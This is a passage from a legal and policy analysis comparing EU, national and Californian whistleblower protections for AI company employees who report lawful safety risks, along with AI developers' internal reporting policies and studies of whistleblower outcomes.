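On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about this gap, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They added that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising those risks with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

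The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay such as shares
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

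These principles apply even when no law has been broken. But they are requests to companies, and an employee could not enforce them in court unless the employer had made them binding.

The AI Act has since regulated some of the risks the signatories had in mind, and the directive now overrides confidentiality agreements that would prevent a protected report. But Article 24 preserves only the rights the directive grants, so the directive would not stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against an employee who told a regulator about a danger the employee knew to be lawful.

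### Four national laws

Article 2(2) of the directive lets member states protect reports about other matters. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had already recommended in 2014 that states protect people who report "a threat or harm to the public interest" they learn of through work. The recommendation, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), also covers someone whose feared threat never happens, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was accurate. That would suit AI safety well, where many concerns are about events that may not happen. But the recommendation does not bind states, and their laws differ.

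| Country | What the law covers besides breaches of law | Must the internal channel accept a report of a lawful danger? |
|---|---|---|
| France | A threat or harm to the general interest | Yes |
| Ireland | Danger to anyone's health or safety, and damage to the environment | Very probably |
| Netherlands | Abuse that affects the public interest | Yes, if improper conduct causes the danger |
| Germany | Nothing, apart from abuses that defeat a rule's purpose | No |

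France has the widest definition of the four. Under *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (Journal officiel, 2022), a whistleblower is someone who reports information about a crime, a breach of the law, or "une menace ou un préjudice pour l'intérêt général" (a threat or harm to the general interest). Because the law lists threats separately from breaches, a report can qualify even if no law was broken. The 2016 version protected reports of threats or harm only if they were "grave" (serious), according to a paper of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The 2022 law dropped that word, so a researcher in Paris no longer has to show that the threat is serious.

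Staff in France can report the same information internally if the facts have occurred, or are very likely to occur, in the organisation. Any company that must have a channel must accept these reports through it. The law mentions internal reporting where it can remedy the "violation", but this is an example and not a condition, because the word "notamment" (in particular) introduces the phrase. An employer might still point out that "violation" suggests a breach.

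French law also helps staff who go outside the company. A whistleblower may report directly to an EU body competent to receive information about breaches covered by the directive, and the AI Office has been such a body since August 2026. This rule does not require the report itself to concern a breach, so a researcher in Paris who told the Office about a danger that breaks no law would have a good claim to protection. An employee may also go public about an imminent or manifest danger to the general interest. Unlike Article 15 of the directive, the French text does not require that danger to come from a breach. Neither route covers defence secrets.

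In return, French law examines motives, which the directive treats as irrelevant. The whistleblower must act in good faith and without direct financial reward. *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026), by the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, describes an employee who threatened to report his employer to an authority in order to get a larger settlement, and made the report only when the negotiations failed. The ombudsman refused to recognise him as a whistleblower. A researcher negotiating severance pay should therefore keep any safety report out of the negotiations.

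The Irish definition is narrower but easier to apply. Section 5 of the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014) lists "relevant wrongdoings", including past, present or likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The Act lists this danger separately from crimes and breaches of legal obligations. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a danger. "Likely" applies to the endangerment, not to an injury, so the Dublin researcher would not have to show that anyone will probably die. The Act also sets no minimum number of victims.

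The original text of the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Irish Statute Book, 2014) also covers likely damage to the environment. It applies whether the wrongdoing occurs in Ireland or elsewhere, so the Dublin researcher can report a danger from a model that colleagues are training in San Francisco. But the Irish list has no general public-interest category. A model that could help thieves empty bank accounts endangers nobody's health, so a researcher would have to find a crime or another breach to report.

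The Irish Act defines wrongdoing through this one list, so an internal channel that rejected safety reports because they involved no breach would be hard to reconcile with the Act. The company could still accept a report, agree that the model carries some danger, and judge that danger acceptable.

The Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 protects reports of a suspected "misstand", or abuse, that affects the public interest. Besides breaches, this includes a danger to public health or safety that results from an improper act or omission. The channels that employers must have cover such reports. A researcher in Amsterdam could probably argue that a company acted improperly if it ignored an alarming test result, but less easily if it weighed the result carefully and went ahead.

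Germany's whistleblowing statute covers all crimes, certain administrative offences and breaches in listed areas, so it does not protect a researcher who reports a danger but concedes that it is lawful. The researcher might be able to rely on the German crime of negligent killing, but that would be a weak basis for a report about a model that has not hurt anyone yet.

These differences matter less for some developers than they appear to in the table. Mistral is based in Paris, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have companies in Ireland, so many of the people in the EU most likely to have a concern about a lawful risk work under French or Irish law, the two more generous laws. But a colleague at a German subsidiary could send the same evidence to the same headquarters and have no claim if the company fired them for it.

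### *Halet v Luxembourg*

Staff may also be able to rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Convention binds the United Kingdom too, so it could help a researcher in London whom the directive does not cover.

Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC. He gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, a few months after a television programme had exposed how Luxembourg taxed such companies. The tax practices were lawful there. A Luxembourg court convicted and fined him because it thought the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest in documents that revealed nothing essential and new. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by twelve votes to five, that the conviction had violated Article 10 (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg,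 Halet v Luxembourg*).

The Strasbourg court applies six criteria to such cases. It asks whether the whistleblower had other channels, whether the information was authentic and in the public interest, and whether they acted in good faith. It also considers the harm that the disclosure caused and the severity of the punishment. In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights ranked information by the weight of the public interest in it:

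1. Unlawful acts or practices carry the most weight.
2. Acts that, "although legal, are reprehensible" carry less.
3. Matters that cause a public debate about whether they harm the public interest carry the least.

The ranking is not rigid. The court wrote that information about lawful but reprehensible or controversial conduct may also be particularly important, and cited an earlier case about staff shortages in care for the elderly. An AI developer that released a model knowing it could help someone make a weapon would struggle to show that its conduct was not at least reprehensible. A decision to publish a model's weights, on which experts disagree, looks more like a matter of debate. The court described that third category mainly in terms of public authorities, but accepted that a private company's conduct can also be of public interest.

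The judgment would also help AI staff whose disclosures add to an existing public debate. The Luxembourg court had counted it against Halet that the debate about tax was already under way. The Strasbourg judges answered that public debates are not "frozen in time" and that people may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. So a developer could not dismiss a leaked test result merely because it is already widely known that AI may be dangerous.

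*Halet* is much less useful to someone who wants to report internally. It concerned a criminal conviction for a leak to a journalist, and it does not require companies to run a channel or answer reports. The court thought an internal report would have been pointless because PwC's tax work was lawful and was its normal business, so Halet's superiors had nothing wrongful to stop. It accepted that an employee in that situation may go straight outside the company, even to the media.

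That reasoning fits some AI cases better than others. A researcher who thinks nobody should build more powerful models objects to the company's normal business, and a handler can do little about that. A researcher who thinks a test was too short is describing something the company could correct in a few weeks. This second researcher would be taking a considerable risk by going to a newspaper first, because the court's general rule, which it repeated in *Halet*, gives priority to internal channels where they exist and work.

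The court also expects whistleblowers to check, as far as they can, that their information is authentic. A researcher can authenticate a test log but not a prediction. The court also counts all the harm a disclosure causes, including to third parties and the public, so publishing a model's instructions for making a pathogen would weigh heavily against the whistleblower.

Above all, the outcome is hard to predict, because the court refused to define "whistle-blower" and decides each case on its own facts. The Convention binds states. A state may have to protect workers against private employers, but a dismissed researcher would normally have to sue in the national courts first. The researcher may win compensation years later, but that prospect gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to report.

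### Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice

In Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, as Zacherl reproduces it, signatories that provide models with systemic risk promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". Measure 8.3 gives examples. One is that staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. Another is that the company does not retaliate against workers who give competent authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

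Both examples concern systemic risk, and neither requires a breach of law. A researcher at a signatory who reports that a lawful release might contribute to a mass-casualty attack would therefore be doing what the Code describes. The Code recognizes such concerns more clearly than any other EU document about AI.

The Code's protection is still weak, because the Code is voluntary and lists these measures only as examples of how to promote a healthy risk culture. A signatory could argue that it promotes such a culture in other ways. The example about retaliation covers information given to authorities, so a worker who reports only to the company has to rely on the example about channels, which does not mention retaliation. This is probably an oversight, since few people would use a channel if the company punished them for it, but an employer's lawyer could still rely on the omission.

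If a signatory fired a researcher for reporting a danger that breaks no law, the researcher could not sue under Measure 8.3. They could tell the AI Office, which might then ask how the company meets Commitment 8. That could embarrass the company or lead to closer supervision, but it would not get the researcher their job back.

The rest of the Code may be more useful, because it creates documents that staff can check the company's conduct against. For example, signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model before they release it. If that report describes a six-week test and the company ran it for one week, staff who were concerned about risk also have evidence that the company gave a regulator false information.

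### California's SB 53

California has dealt with lawful risk more directly through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version argued that staff who warn of such risks need stronger protection because the models are complex, opaque and lack comprehensive oversight. Before SB 53, the state's general whistleblowing law protected only reports of legal violations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

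SB 53 protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from their employer's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Internal reports therefore have the same protection as external ones, which Measure 8.3 does not state explicitly.

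The definition of catastrophic risk is long. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
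- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These thresholds apply to the size of the incident, not to the expected number of deaths. A model with a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people could qualify, because the attack would kill more than 50 people and someone could call a 1% chance "material". The expected number of deaths in that case is 100, but a model certain to cause 49 deaths would not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI objects to this result and notes that New York's whistleblowing law covers significant harm to even one person. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large.

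Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal process for these employees to report anonymously. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the employee need only believe "in good faith" that the information indicates such a danger, and the company must send monthly updates on the matter. Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except where the report accuses them, as Tech Policy Press explains in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

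In some ways this channel is better than Article 9 of the directive requires. If the Dublin researcher had worked in San Francisco and reported on 7 September, an update would have been due by about 7 October, twelve days before the release. The board would also have heard of the report by the end of the year, whether or not the handler chose to involve it.

But SB 53 leaves out many people whom the directive protects. It protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute thinks this probably includes most people who work on safety, but a court could read it more narrowly. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. The law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the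 AI Act's threshold. In January 2026 the Institute knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI.

Even employees who qualify may be left unprotected because the two standards of belief differ. An employee may use the anonymous process in good faith without having "reasonable cause" for the concern. If someone then identifies them and the company retaliates, they may have no claim under the section on catastrophic risk, even though they used the channel as the law intended. An employee can avoid this by writing down the evidence for the danger before reporting it.

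The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with revenue of $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. They point out that the Attorney General's office is hiring an AI expert, and cite research in which companies improved their internal reporting policies once regulators took whistleblower protection seriously.

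### Five cases

The table compares these laws on five concerns a researcher might have. It assumes the researcher has good evidence, knows the conduct is lawful under EU rules, and works in the place named. For California, it also assumes SB 53 covers both the developer and the employee.

| Concern | Directive | France | Ireland | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cuts a weapons test from six weeks to one, but still meets Article 55 | No | If other evidence points to a threat | If other evidence points to a danger to people | Only with evidence of a specific catastrophic danger |
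| An unreleased model runs code inside the company with little monitoring | No | Yes | If it endangers health or safety | If the danger is catastrophic |
| The company drops a voluntary promise to let outsiders test its models | No | If this creates a threat | If this endangers people | Yes, if it breaks its published safety framework |
| A researcher predicts that the next model will help people make pathogens | No | Uncertain | Possibly | Uncertain |
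| A dangerous model falls below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes | If the danger is catastrophic |

The shortened test is harder to report than it looks, because a short test may miss a danger but does not show that one exists. The report would be much stronger if the researcher could add, for example, that the previous model had started to give usable answers only in the fourth week of testing. The company's own records would then suggest that it is stopping before the danger appears. This evidence might also turn the concern into a potential breach, because a developer that ignores it may not be using adequate methods.

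SB 53 is clearer than European law on risky internal use. Its definition refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it applies even if customers never see the model. Under the directive, the table's answer is "no" only because the researcher knows that the conduct is lawful. Most employees would do better to report such use as a suspected breach, since whether the AI Act covers internal use is still unsettled.

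ISO 37002 counts a breach of the company's own policies as wrongdoing, but the French and Irish laws do so only if the breach creates a threat or danger, so a broken promise alone is not enough. In California, whether an employee can report a broken promise depends on where the company made it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so any employee may report that the company has stopped keeping a promise made there. The company can lawfully change the framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change. If the promise was only in a blog post or an interview, the framework rules do not apply, though a misleading statement about catastrophic risk may also be a violation.

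The forecast is the hardest of the five. French staff may report facts that are "very likely" to occur, and a company might say that a model it has not trained yet is not a fact. The researcher could answer that the relevant fact is the company's existing decision to train it. Irish law requires only a reasonable belief that people are "likely" to be endangered. A graph showing that each of the last three models gave usable help twice as often as the one before would support such a belief, but a general feeling that progress is too fast would not. SB 53 covers "foreseeable" risks from development, but a danger must also be "specific and substantial", which is hard to show for a model that nobody can test yet.

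A model below the AI Act's threshold is an easier case, because danger is not defined by computing operations in French or Irish law. In SB 53, computing operations only determine which developers are covered. Once a company has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations, the definition of catastrophic risk extends to its smaller models too. A start-up that has trained only small models is outside the law, even if one of them is unusually good at designing viruses. In the EU, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, so a report to the AI Office could help bring it under Article 55.

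### Should the law cover more?

Hilton and colleagues made the main case for a wider scope. Lawmakers need years to regulate a new danger, and in the meantime staff at the developers may be the only people who can see it. If the law protects staff only after a rule exists, that protection comes too late for dangers that nobody foresaw.

A wider scope would also be simpler for the person reporting. Under the directive, a researcher must form a view on Article 55, the research exclusion and the national list of covered laws before they know whether they are protected. In France, they can mostly focus on the model, which they already know about. For AI, the directive falls short of a recommendation by a UN expert on freedom of expression, quoted by the European Court of Human Rights in *Halet*, that potential whistleblowers should be able to understand easily which disclosures are protected.

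Opponents can object that "a threat to the general interest" is simple only because it is vague, and that neither the employer nor the employee can predict how a court will interpret it. Luxembourg's government made a similar objection in *Halet*, warning that companies and their clients would never be safe from disclosures if protection extended beyond unlawful or harmful conduct to confidential business generally. But precise definitions have drawbacks too. The Institute for Law & AI fears that the exact numbers in SB 53 will deter people from reporting, because an employee can hardly calculate whether a new kind of risk would kill 40 people or 60. The French experience is also fairly reassuring. According to the Défenseur des droits, most of the bodies that apply the definition agree on what it means, and differences of interpretation have so far been limited.

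A more practical worry is that too many reports could overload the authorities that receive them. The French ombudsman received about 80 whistleblowing complaints a year between 2017 and 2020 and more than 900 in 2025. It says the authorities that handle external reports face a "crise de croissance" (growth crisis). If the AI Office's small staff had to read every employee's fears about AI, they might miss an important report.

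Those figures do not show that the wide definition caused the increase. France already protected reports of threats to the general interest when the number was about 80, although the threats had to be grave. The sharp rise began with the 2022 reform, which also strengthened protection and designated authorities to receive reports. The ombudsman most often refuses whistleblower status because the person is complaining only about their own treatment, which is unrelated to lawful risks. It also rejects accusations made without supporting evidence. Internal channels in France still receive few reports, so overload is not yet a reason for a company to refuse concerns about risk.

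The danger of leaks is a stronger objection. If any employee who feared a future catastrophe could publish internal documents, some would release information about AI models that an attacker needs. This is a reason to restrict public disclosure, but internal reports need not reveal anything to outsiders. Hilton and colleagues accepted much of the objection, agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. A company that offers such a process therefore has a stronger case for asking its employees not to speak publicly.

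Employers may also fear that every disagreement will become a protected report. Almost every important release has an opponent, and a poor performer might file a safety concern to make dismissal more difficult. The law can limit this by requiring reports to contain specific facts. "The safeguards failed in 9 of 40 attempts and we release on Monday" would qualify, but "we are moving too fast" would not, because it is only an opinion. Even when a report is protected, the company could still release the model as long as it did not punish the researcher who wrote the report.

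A more basic objection is that a report about lawful conduct gives an authority nothing to enforce. California's Attorney General faces this problem, and it explains why a directive meant to improve the enforcement of EU law covers only breaches. The objection is much weaker inside a company, where managers can postpone a release or add a safeguard without a legal violation. The best compromise would probably be a different standard for each route. An internal channel could accept any specific concern about serious harm, with full protection from retaliation. An authority could require evidence of a substantial danger, and protection for going public could remain limited to emergencies and cases where the other routes have failed. Member states can already do this under Article 2(2), and France has done a good part of it.

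## What is known about how internal channels work

French law can require a developer to accept a report about a danger that breaks no law, but staff also need to know what the company will do with the report. Only two of nine large AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish a whistleblowing policy, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute, which grades developers twice a year, gave all nine a score of zero for measuring how well their channels work.

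### What the developers publish

The table covers the four largest American developers in the index, plus Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris. Where the table gives no deadline, the Institute had found no clear one by 3 June 2026.

| Developer | What is public | Anonymous reports | Deadlines | Are lawful risk concerns accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | Yes | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | Yes |
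| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety framework | Yes | None | Yes, by its own account |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | No two-way system found | None | Not stated |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | Yes | None | Yes, by its own account |
| xAI | A statement that staff may warn governments of imminent threats | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | Yes | None | Not stated, but French law requires it |

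OpenAI's policy is the only public one with terms written for the EU. The other companies may have such terms in internal documents for their staff in Dublin or Paris, but job applicants and outside evaluators can't check.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy lets employees, interns and the extended workforce report both misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes any violation of law and intentional violations of the company's own AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, even if no rule has been broken. Examples include weak safeguards against known misuse and new risks from a model's abilities, so the policy covers most of the lawful concerns that the directive leaves out.

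The company handles the two kinds of report quite differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Compliance or the Integrity Line, if ordinary discussion is not enough |
| First reply | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline, but Compliance says when the review is over |
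| What the company examines | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information |
| Who else may hear of it | The appropriate manager, and sometimes the board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

If the Dublin researcher had worked for OpenAI's Irish company and reported the missing test on 7 September as a breach of the AI Act, the policy would have treated the breach as misconduct. A first reply would have been due by 9 September and an update by 7 October, twelve days before the release. If the researcher had reported only that the model was dangerous, the policy would have set no deadlines. Someone who could describe a concern either way therefore has reason to name the law.

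The review of a safety concern is also narrow. Compliance may close the review after finding that the concern is about a business decision the company is making "with appropriate stakeholder involvement". If the chief executive, the head of product and the general counsel had all seen the failed test and approved the launch anyway, a reviewer could conclude that the right people had decided with sufficient information. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. The process does provide a route to a board committee, which Article 9 of the directive does not require.

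OpenAI promises not to retaliate over either kind of report. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager could describe a punitive review in those words. The employer would have to justify the review in court if the directive protected the report, but a researcher in Germany who raised a concern about lawful conduct would have little to rely on besides the policy.

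The EU appendix applies in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. It repeats the directive's rules on protected persons, meetings and confidentiality. It covers potential breaches of "applicable EU law", even where it is unclear how that law applies. This helps with reports about internal models or research, where lawyers disagree about the AI Act. For Ireland, the policy also covers dangers to health, safety or the environment, but it doesn't specify which of the two procedures the company will use for reports of these dangers.

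The appendix suggests that a person may be protected in going public after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. This is wrong, and someone who relied on it could lose their job. Under the wording of Article 15, an internal report alone is not enough for protection on that ground.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had criticised the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy and discussed it with the company. It found that the new policy wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive among the leading developers. The remaining gaps it lists include no appeal, no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders, and no clear sign that Compliance is independent of Legal and HR. AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the company's promises where these go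 beyond existing legal rights.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Anthropic's public policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2026) released an update to staff in February and posted it on 24 March. The update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, which AIWI had also noted about the first version. Anthropic told the Institute that a second, internal policy covers violations of law and of other company rules.

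A channel for reporting breaches of a voluntary framework covers only the commitments currently in the framework. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May. According to the Future of Life Institute, the rewrite replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. A researcher could have reported a failure to pause unilaterally as a breach of the old text, but would struggle to do so under the new one. Laws change more slowly than voluntary frameworks, and the company can't change them alone.

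In the Institute's survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said that their policies cover credible safety concerns that "may not violate specific policies", including loss-of-control scenarios. OpenAI's published policy supports its answer. Anthropic's public policy is about noncompliance, so its answer is presumably based on its internal policy.

Google DeepMind has not published its own whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct lists channels for raising concerns and bans retaliation, for employees and the extended workforce. The company gave the Institute more detail in 2025 and reported no changes in 2026. Based on those answers, it received full marks for protecting people who report poor management of AI risks. This suggests that such reports are protected even if they do not identify an illegal act, but outsiders have no published policy to check this against.

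Meta has a whistleblower policy that only its personnel can read, and is writing a further procedure for AI. Staff will be able to report, anonymously if they wish, a breach of its AI safety framework or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. All these reports will reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Article 9 of the directive requires an impartial handler, and the Chief AI Officer would not be impartial about a report on a launch that officer wanted.

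xAI told the Institute in 2025 that it had a policy but did not publish it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Mistral states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel for "potential issues or fraud concerns". Its staff in Paris therefore have about the widest legal protection of anyone in the industry and some of the least public information about how to use it.

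### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria, which it derived from ISO 37002, the directive, guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce and its own list of AI risks. The overall score is the average of five category scores, and a company gets zero wherever the Institute has no information.

| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
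|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigation | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The order of the first three means little. Google hasn't published a policy but scores above OpenAI because the Institute counts survey answers as evidence, even though it can't verify them. OpenAI also got zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although according to its policy the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with people "while maintaining your anonymity". Ten points for that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google.

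The row on running and checking the system is more informative. It covers whether companies measure results, keep secure records, set retention periods, train staff and have outsiders audit the channel. Meta got ten points for training, and every other score in the row is zero. For staff in the EU, some of this is required by law, since Article 18 of the directive requires companies to record every report. A zero may only mean that the company keeps its procedures private. Companies can be more open, though, and the Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of companies that share information about their systems, including yearly statistics. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI had not committed to publishing figures on the channel's use when it first published its policy in October 2024.

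Seven outside experts also grade each company's overall governance, using evidence on its structure, track record and policy. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F. Reviewers found that several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had track records that did not match their policies.

### Disputes with staff

The record on how internal channels work consists mostly of disputes that reached the press or a court. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI had introduced its anonymous Integrity Line that April, but an anonymous line would not have helped with a penalty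 that applied to everyone who left without signing.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. In the EU, if her report had concerned a breach covered by the Directive, the company would have had to prove that the dismissal was not retaliation.

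In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that further firings at OpenAI this autumn show the danger of leaving developers to supervise themselves. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative and takes a clear side in this debate. Neither side's account is enough to establish why someone was dismissed.

A London employment tribunal dismissed all three claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind has brought a claim that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work. Google disputes this.

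An emergency arbitration ruling forbids a former Meta director to promote her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. Under Article 24 of the directive, such an agreement could not block a protected report, but much of what people put in a memoir would not qualify as one.

These cases are a poor measure of how well channels perform. In several, the person objected openly, in meetings or in public, and it is unclear whether anyone filed a formal report. Cases in which a channel worked well would rarely make the news, because the company would have fixed the problem and kept the employee.

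### Whether staff know and trust their channels

A staff survey would be more informative than a list of disputes. The Future of Life Institute suggests as a standard that at least 70% of staff agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It lists no such survey for any of the nine companies.

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their whistleblowing policies. The claim comes from a campaign for companies to publish those policies, and it does not give a rate for any one developer. It is still plausible, because most of these companies don't show their policies to outsiders and some have rewritten them recently. A company could check by asking its staff where they would report a hidden test result and whether they would expect to keep their jobs afterward.

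The Initiative also warns AI staff about internal reporting in general. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved internal whistleblowers. This figure does not by itself show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally and employers punish internal and external reporters equally often, then 95% of retaliation cases will involve internal reports. Comparing the risks would also require knowing how many people used each route without retaliation.

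Some of the American advice also depends on American law. The US Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a major finance law, do not protect people who report only to their employer and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The EU directive protects people who report a breach internally as fully as those who report externally. The advice to avoid a channel run by company lawyers carries over better to Europe, because a lawyer's duty to the company is much the same there.

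### Thirty whistleblowers

Evidence from other industries is broader. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the US-based Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work, and gave a range where the evidence was unclear.

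| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower received death threats | 13% |
| The whistleblower reported anonymously | 13% |
| The first report was internal | 50% |
| The last report was external | Over 80% |
| The whistleblower had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |

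The movement from internal to external reports is consistent with companies ignoring the first report. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was continuing when the person reported it, and where the end date is known, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. A whistleblower in such a case can try the employer first and go to a regulator months later, but the Dublin researcher doesn't have that long because the release is six weeks away.

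Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, most of them famous. They think the low share of anonymous reports probably reflects which stories become well known. They argue that other findings are more reliable, because earlier studies without this bias also found that people move towards external routes and often act from moral motives.

The study's selection of cases is a bigger problem for questions about internal channels than for most of its other questions. Suppose 100 employees each report a serious problem internally, and their companies quietly fix 90 of the problems. The other ten employees go to a newspaper, and some become famous. A researcher who samples from lists of famous whistleblowers will see only cases from those ten and might conclude that internal reporting always fails. The study is therefore useful on what happens to people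 after a channel has failed, but it provides almost no evidence of how often channels fail.

Thirty cases is also a small sample. Even if the lists fairly represented all whistleblowers, the true share who first reported internally could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal to developers, cites a higher SEC figure: three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried internal routes. Award recipients may not represent all whistleblowers either, since the SEC pays only for information that leads to a successful case.

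About three-quarters of Beri and Baker's cases are American, and the typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees. All the cases predate the national laws that put the directive into effect. Those laws reverse the burden of proof in retaliation claims, a protection that few of the 30 people studied could have used, so the retaliation rate may be too high for the EU. The rate may also be too low for AI, where a handful of employers can keep someone from working in the field. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

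### Corporate hotlines

In one of two American studies of ordinary corporate channels from 2020, the Harvard researcher Eugene Soltes tested hotlines by sending inquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 companies. Roughly a fifth of the hotlines had an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that did not work. A company can find such faults in an afternoon by testing its own hotline, so an AI developer should not have them.

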